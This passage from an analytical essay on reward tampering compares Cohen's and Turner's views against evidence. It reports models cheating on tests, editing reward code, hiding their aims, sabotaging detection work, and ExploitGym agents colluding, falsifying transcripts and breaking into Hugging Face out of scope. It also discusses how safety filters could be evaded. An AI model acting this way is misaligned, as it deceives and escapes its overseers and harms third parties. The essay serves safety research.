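Several of these assumptions interact. Suppose honest work yields a reward of 0.6 per step, controlling the camera would yield 1 per step, and testing the hypotheses uses up one step that would otherwise go to honest work. If the agent gives the camera hypothesis a probability of 0.1, the test adds an expected 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 reward for each step that remains afterwards. The total gain exceeds the 0.6 lost during the test if more than 15 steps remain. If the probability is one in a million, more than 1.5 million steps must remain. A short horizon or a strong initial bias against the camera hypothesis can therefore prevent the experiment, but an agent that plans far enough ahead will run it even if it considers the hypothesis unlikely.

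Cohen's personal estimate is that there is at most a 10 percent chance that every agent capable of taking over the world would break at least one of the theory's assumptions if its developers weren't trying to make it do so. He doesn't claim that human-level systems are dangerous in this way, so good behavior in today's models is little evidence against his view.

### Reward as a way of shaping the agent

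*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues that training on reward need not produce an agent that wants reward. Turner defines a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably chooses to get reward without completing its task rather than complete the task without getting reward. In his view, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and these are usually about the task.

Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The robot's network is processing rubbish and bins at the time, so training strengthens its tendency to recognise rubbish and throw it away. Later the robot learns that the button exists. Pressing it would make the robot more inclined to press it again and less inclined to deal with rubbish. Turner sees no reason for a robot that wants tidy rooms to press the button, and he thinks an intelligent one would avoid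 it to protect its existing goals.

He also rejects the argument that because training selects for agents that receive a lot of reward, it selects for agents that pursue reward. If a robot earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object in the room, training selects equally for reaching the goal and for reaching red objects. Evolution selected for genetic fitness, but people don't generally try to maximise it. Some learning algorithms are proven to find the policy with the highest reward, but the proofs assume thorough exploration, and an agent that tried every action in the real world would soon destroy itself.

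Cohen replies with the example of an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it must use its early attempts to find out what produces reward in each game. An agent that has learned to do this could apply the same strategy elsewhere. Turner also cites people as evidence that learners needn't seek reward. Cohen answers that people have many innate drives, such as sexual attraction, so they are not pure reinforcement learners, and their lack of interest in maximising dopamine is weak evidence about whether such learners seek reward.

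The games show that a capable agent sometimes has to investigate an unfamiliar score, but not that it would prefer the score to the achievement it measures, because in an ordinary game the two go together. Turner's argument also has a gap. A robot may start out wanting tidy rooms, but an agent trained on thousands of unrelated tasks might learn that they all have a grader in common. He acknowledged that a broad curriculum could strengthen thoughts about reward, although it would also strengthen every other motive that leads the agent to do the tasks.

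The disagreement is partly about which systems the claim covers. Turner later limited his essay to model-free policy-gradient training, which adjusts behaviour directly without using a model of the world to plan. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports the writer Gwern's objection that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. *Two notions of a goal* adds that a system that stops training before deployment learns from feedback and chooses actions in separate processes, while a system that keeps learning does both together. A value-learning agent keeps learning and plans using what it expects to learn, so it fits Cohen's assumptions better than Turner's. Most current language models are closer to the systems Turner describes.

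Turner's account predicts that trained systems will repeat whatever earned reward, including cheating, but will rarely give up a task just to raise the reward signal. Cohen's account predicts that a sufficiently capable, far-sighted agent will investigate the source of its reward and then secure it. To compare these predictions with the evidence, we have to distinguish tampering with the reward process from exploiting a flawed test, for example by writing a program that passes only the known tests. Everitt and colleagues count changing either the grading code or its output as tampering.

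### What language models have learned to do in training

The first well-known experiment on tampering by language models is now mainly of historical interest, because the models were much weaker than today's. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained a model on a series of tasks that it could game in increasingly serious ways. In an early task, it could earn reward by flattering a user's political views, and in a later one, by editing a checklist to hide unfinished work. They then gave it a task it had not trained on, in which it had access to code that computed its reward.

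The model edited its own reward in well under 1 percent of about 33,000 trials. This counts as true tampering because the model changed the code instead of finding a poor solution that the code accepted. Turner regards the low rate as support for his view, because the model left an obviously vulnerable reward function alone almost every time. But a comparison model trained only to be helpful never tampered in 100,000 trials, so learning to exploit flawed tests made tampering somewhat more likely. The experiment shows that exploiting flawed tests can generalise to reward tampering, but it does not show that this would happen often in ordinary training.

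In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic led by Monte MacDiarmid studied the same progression in more realistic conditions. They told a model that had learned only to predict text about ways to cheat on programming tests, either through specially written documents or in its instructions. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's production training, choosing tasks whose tests could be cheated in these ways.

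The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. At about the same point in training, it also began to behave badly in situations unrelated to programming tests. When asked about its goals, it reasoned about hiding its real aims in half of its responses. When asked to help write code for detecting this kind of cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12 percent of the time. Further safety training on chat conversations made it behave well in chat, but it still behaved badly as an agent on longer tasks.

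Three remedies helped: preventing the cheating, using more varied safety training, and telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable. With the last remedy, the model still cheated more than 99 percent of the time, but its harmful behaviour elsewhere fell by 75 to 90 percent. What the model learned therefore depended on both the reward and how its instructions presented the cheating.

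Most of this cheating exploited flawed tests, but some of the tricks changed how the testing program reported its results, which is closer to tampering. The researchers had taught the model the tricks and chosen vulnerable tasks, so the study doesn't show how often models discover such cheating unaided. But rewarding the wrong behaviour did change the system's apparent motives. The formal proposals leave out this problem because they deal with what an agent with a given prior would choose.

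Turner has since revised part of his argument. He had assumed that an agent would learn about reward only after training had given it other goals. But language models learn about reward from text before reinforcement learning starts, so this training could strengthen thoughts about reward early on. He now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary training won't produce it spontaneously.

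### Cheating in METR's evaluation

The AI evaluation organisation METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and found more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup. METR counts a model as cheating when it raises its score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model used intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

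The evaluation was meant to find the model's time horizon, the length of task that it completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains that the set contains more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a whole day. The result depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
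|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours | beyond the range the tasks can measure |

METR regards none of these as a robust measure of the model's abilities. In both examples of cheating, the model exploited a flawed test by looking for the answers, and it did not change the scoring code. The examples show that a capable model will look for information about how it is scored, but they don't show whether it values the score for its own sake. METR adds that the wording of tasks and prompts can affect how often a model cheats.

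OpenAI also told METR about incidents during internal use, including attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had noticed and reported such open misconduct. But METR said it could become more worried if future models misbehaved openly much less often, because they might have learned to evade detection. OpenAI had the right to review METR's account before publication, but METR says the review changed none of its conclusions.

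### The agents that studied their scorer

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a cybersecurity evaluation. An early account in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* said they did so to steal solutions to the benchmark. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' transcripts and messages. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, they concluded instead that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the scorer worked.

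In the evaluation, called ExploitGym, each agent had to break into a program through one particular weakness. Its creators estimate that this is impossible for about 30 to 40 percent of the programs. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours, they worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task without solving it.

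They didn't simply submit these answers, because they had concluded from a paper about the benchmark that the scorer would read their transcripts and fail them if they had got the answer in the wrong way. This mistaken belief led to much of what they did next. They looked for ways to replace the target programs with easier ones, alter the record of their actions, or interfere with the grading. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, where they hoped to learn more about the scorer from records of other runs.

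The agents faked parts of the record in about 7 percent of the transcripts examined. Wijk and colleagues found small, obvious trials, but couldn't rule out subtler ones. Falsifying the record that a scorer is supposed to read is an attempt to corrupt its input, whereas searching for information about the scorer is not yet tampering. The agents went further than the model in METR's June evaluation, because they were trying to change the evidence of what they had done.

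This looks like the early part of Cohen's argument, since the agents formed hypotheses about what determined their score and ran experiments to test them. But the score came from an evaluation, and nothing in the investigation shows that the agents valued reward itself. Some even risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, which would be odd for an agent that cared only about its own score. The sacrifice was sometimes small, because agents that expected to fail anyway were easier to recruit. One researcher also noted that the agents had received some training in collaboration.

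The incident can't settle the dispute with Turner either. His definition requires that an agent be able to choose between getting reward without doing the task and doing the task without getting reward, and agents with impossible tasks didn't have that choice. Their written reasoning is also ambiguous. A model that writes about getting a high score may be aiming for the score itself or for something the score would help it achieve, or it may just mean that it should do well. The investigators did not study how training had produced the behaviour.

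Another weakness in the evidence is that the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, because there were about 1,300 of them and many were millions of tokens long. Copies of the same model made up about 5 percent of the agents involved in the attack. The investigators checked some of the model's work by hand and found errors, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

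### Applying a prior and a ban to a neural network

Everitt and Hutter tested their consistency-preserving agent in a world of 20 states, and nobody appears to have published a comparable test with a large neural network. Related safety designs have also been hard to turn into working systems. Cohen designed a pessimistic agent that in theory should avoid risky experiments, but he said on the Hear This Idea podcast that he was having trouble making a practical version run efficiently.

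The consistency test works only if designers can query the agent's beliefs. A language model will give a probability if asked, but that answer is also a product of training and may not match the predictions that guide the model's actions. Designers could train a separate network to predict rewards, but the test would then apply to that network's beliefs instead of the agent's. With an accurate reading of the agent's own predictions, the test would have caught the ExploitGym agents' plans to fool a transcript check that didn't exist, because it depends on what an agent expects to happen.

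An agent that predicts accurately can still cheat if its network's description of the world leaves out the cheating. Suppose the agent expects a faked solution to pass with probability 0.9, and the test allows a difference of 0.1 between this probability and the prior's. If the description of the resulting state includes the fakery, a sensible prior puts the probability of a pass close to 0, and the test bans the plan. If the description includes only the correct answer that the agent submitted, the prior might put the probability at 0.95, and the test would allow the plan.

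Designers therefore need a class of utility functions that score what happened rather than what the grader saw. The reward models used to train language models mostly score text, so they have the same weakness as a camera pointed at a box. Cohen argues that people can't write a function that correctly scores every sequence of actions and observations, because they would have to know what each sequence meant for the world.

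A prior could instead make the camera hypothesis very improbable. In the interview, a host suggests covering the camera during training and telling the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen replies that the agent could still believe that reward is what the camera sees unless someone signals otherwise. That hypothesis is more complicated, and he thinks it is worth investigating whether designers could complicate it enough for the agent to dismiss it. Under a prior that halves a hypothesis's probability for each extra bit, 20 extra bits would reduce a probability of 0.1 to about one in ten million. In the earlier example, the agent would then run the test only if it had about 16 million steps left, instead of 15 steps. But nobody knows how to measure or fix such a prior inside a trained network, and the Anthropic study suggests that later training could change it.

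The network also needs a decision procedure that obeys the ban. Everitt and Hutter's agent can check a list of possible actions, but a language model has no such list because it produces its actions piece by piece. Training it to avoid banned actions might only teach it to avoid detection, as happened with the agents in REALab that learned to move their blocks a little at a time. Stating the ban in its instructions isn't enough either. Wijk and colleagues found that the ExploitGym agents, which had been instructed to use only the intended weakness, joined the attack on Hugging Face even though they recognised it was out of scope.

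Designers could put a separate filter between the model and the world. The filter would need access to the agent's actual actions, because some of the ExploitGym agents learned to make the record show one action while they carried out another. It would also have to evaluate groups of agents together, because one agent can ruin its own run to learn about the scorer, and other agents can then use what it learned to cheat. The consistency test would miss this when applied to the first agent alone. That agent expects to fail, and an honest judge would fail it too, so its predicted reward matches the prior.
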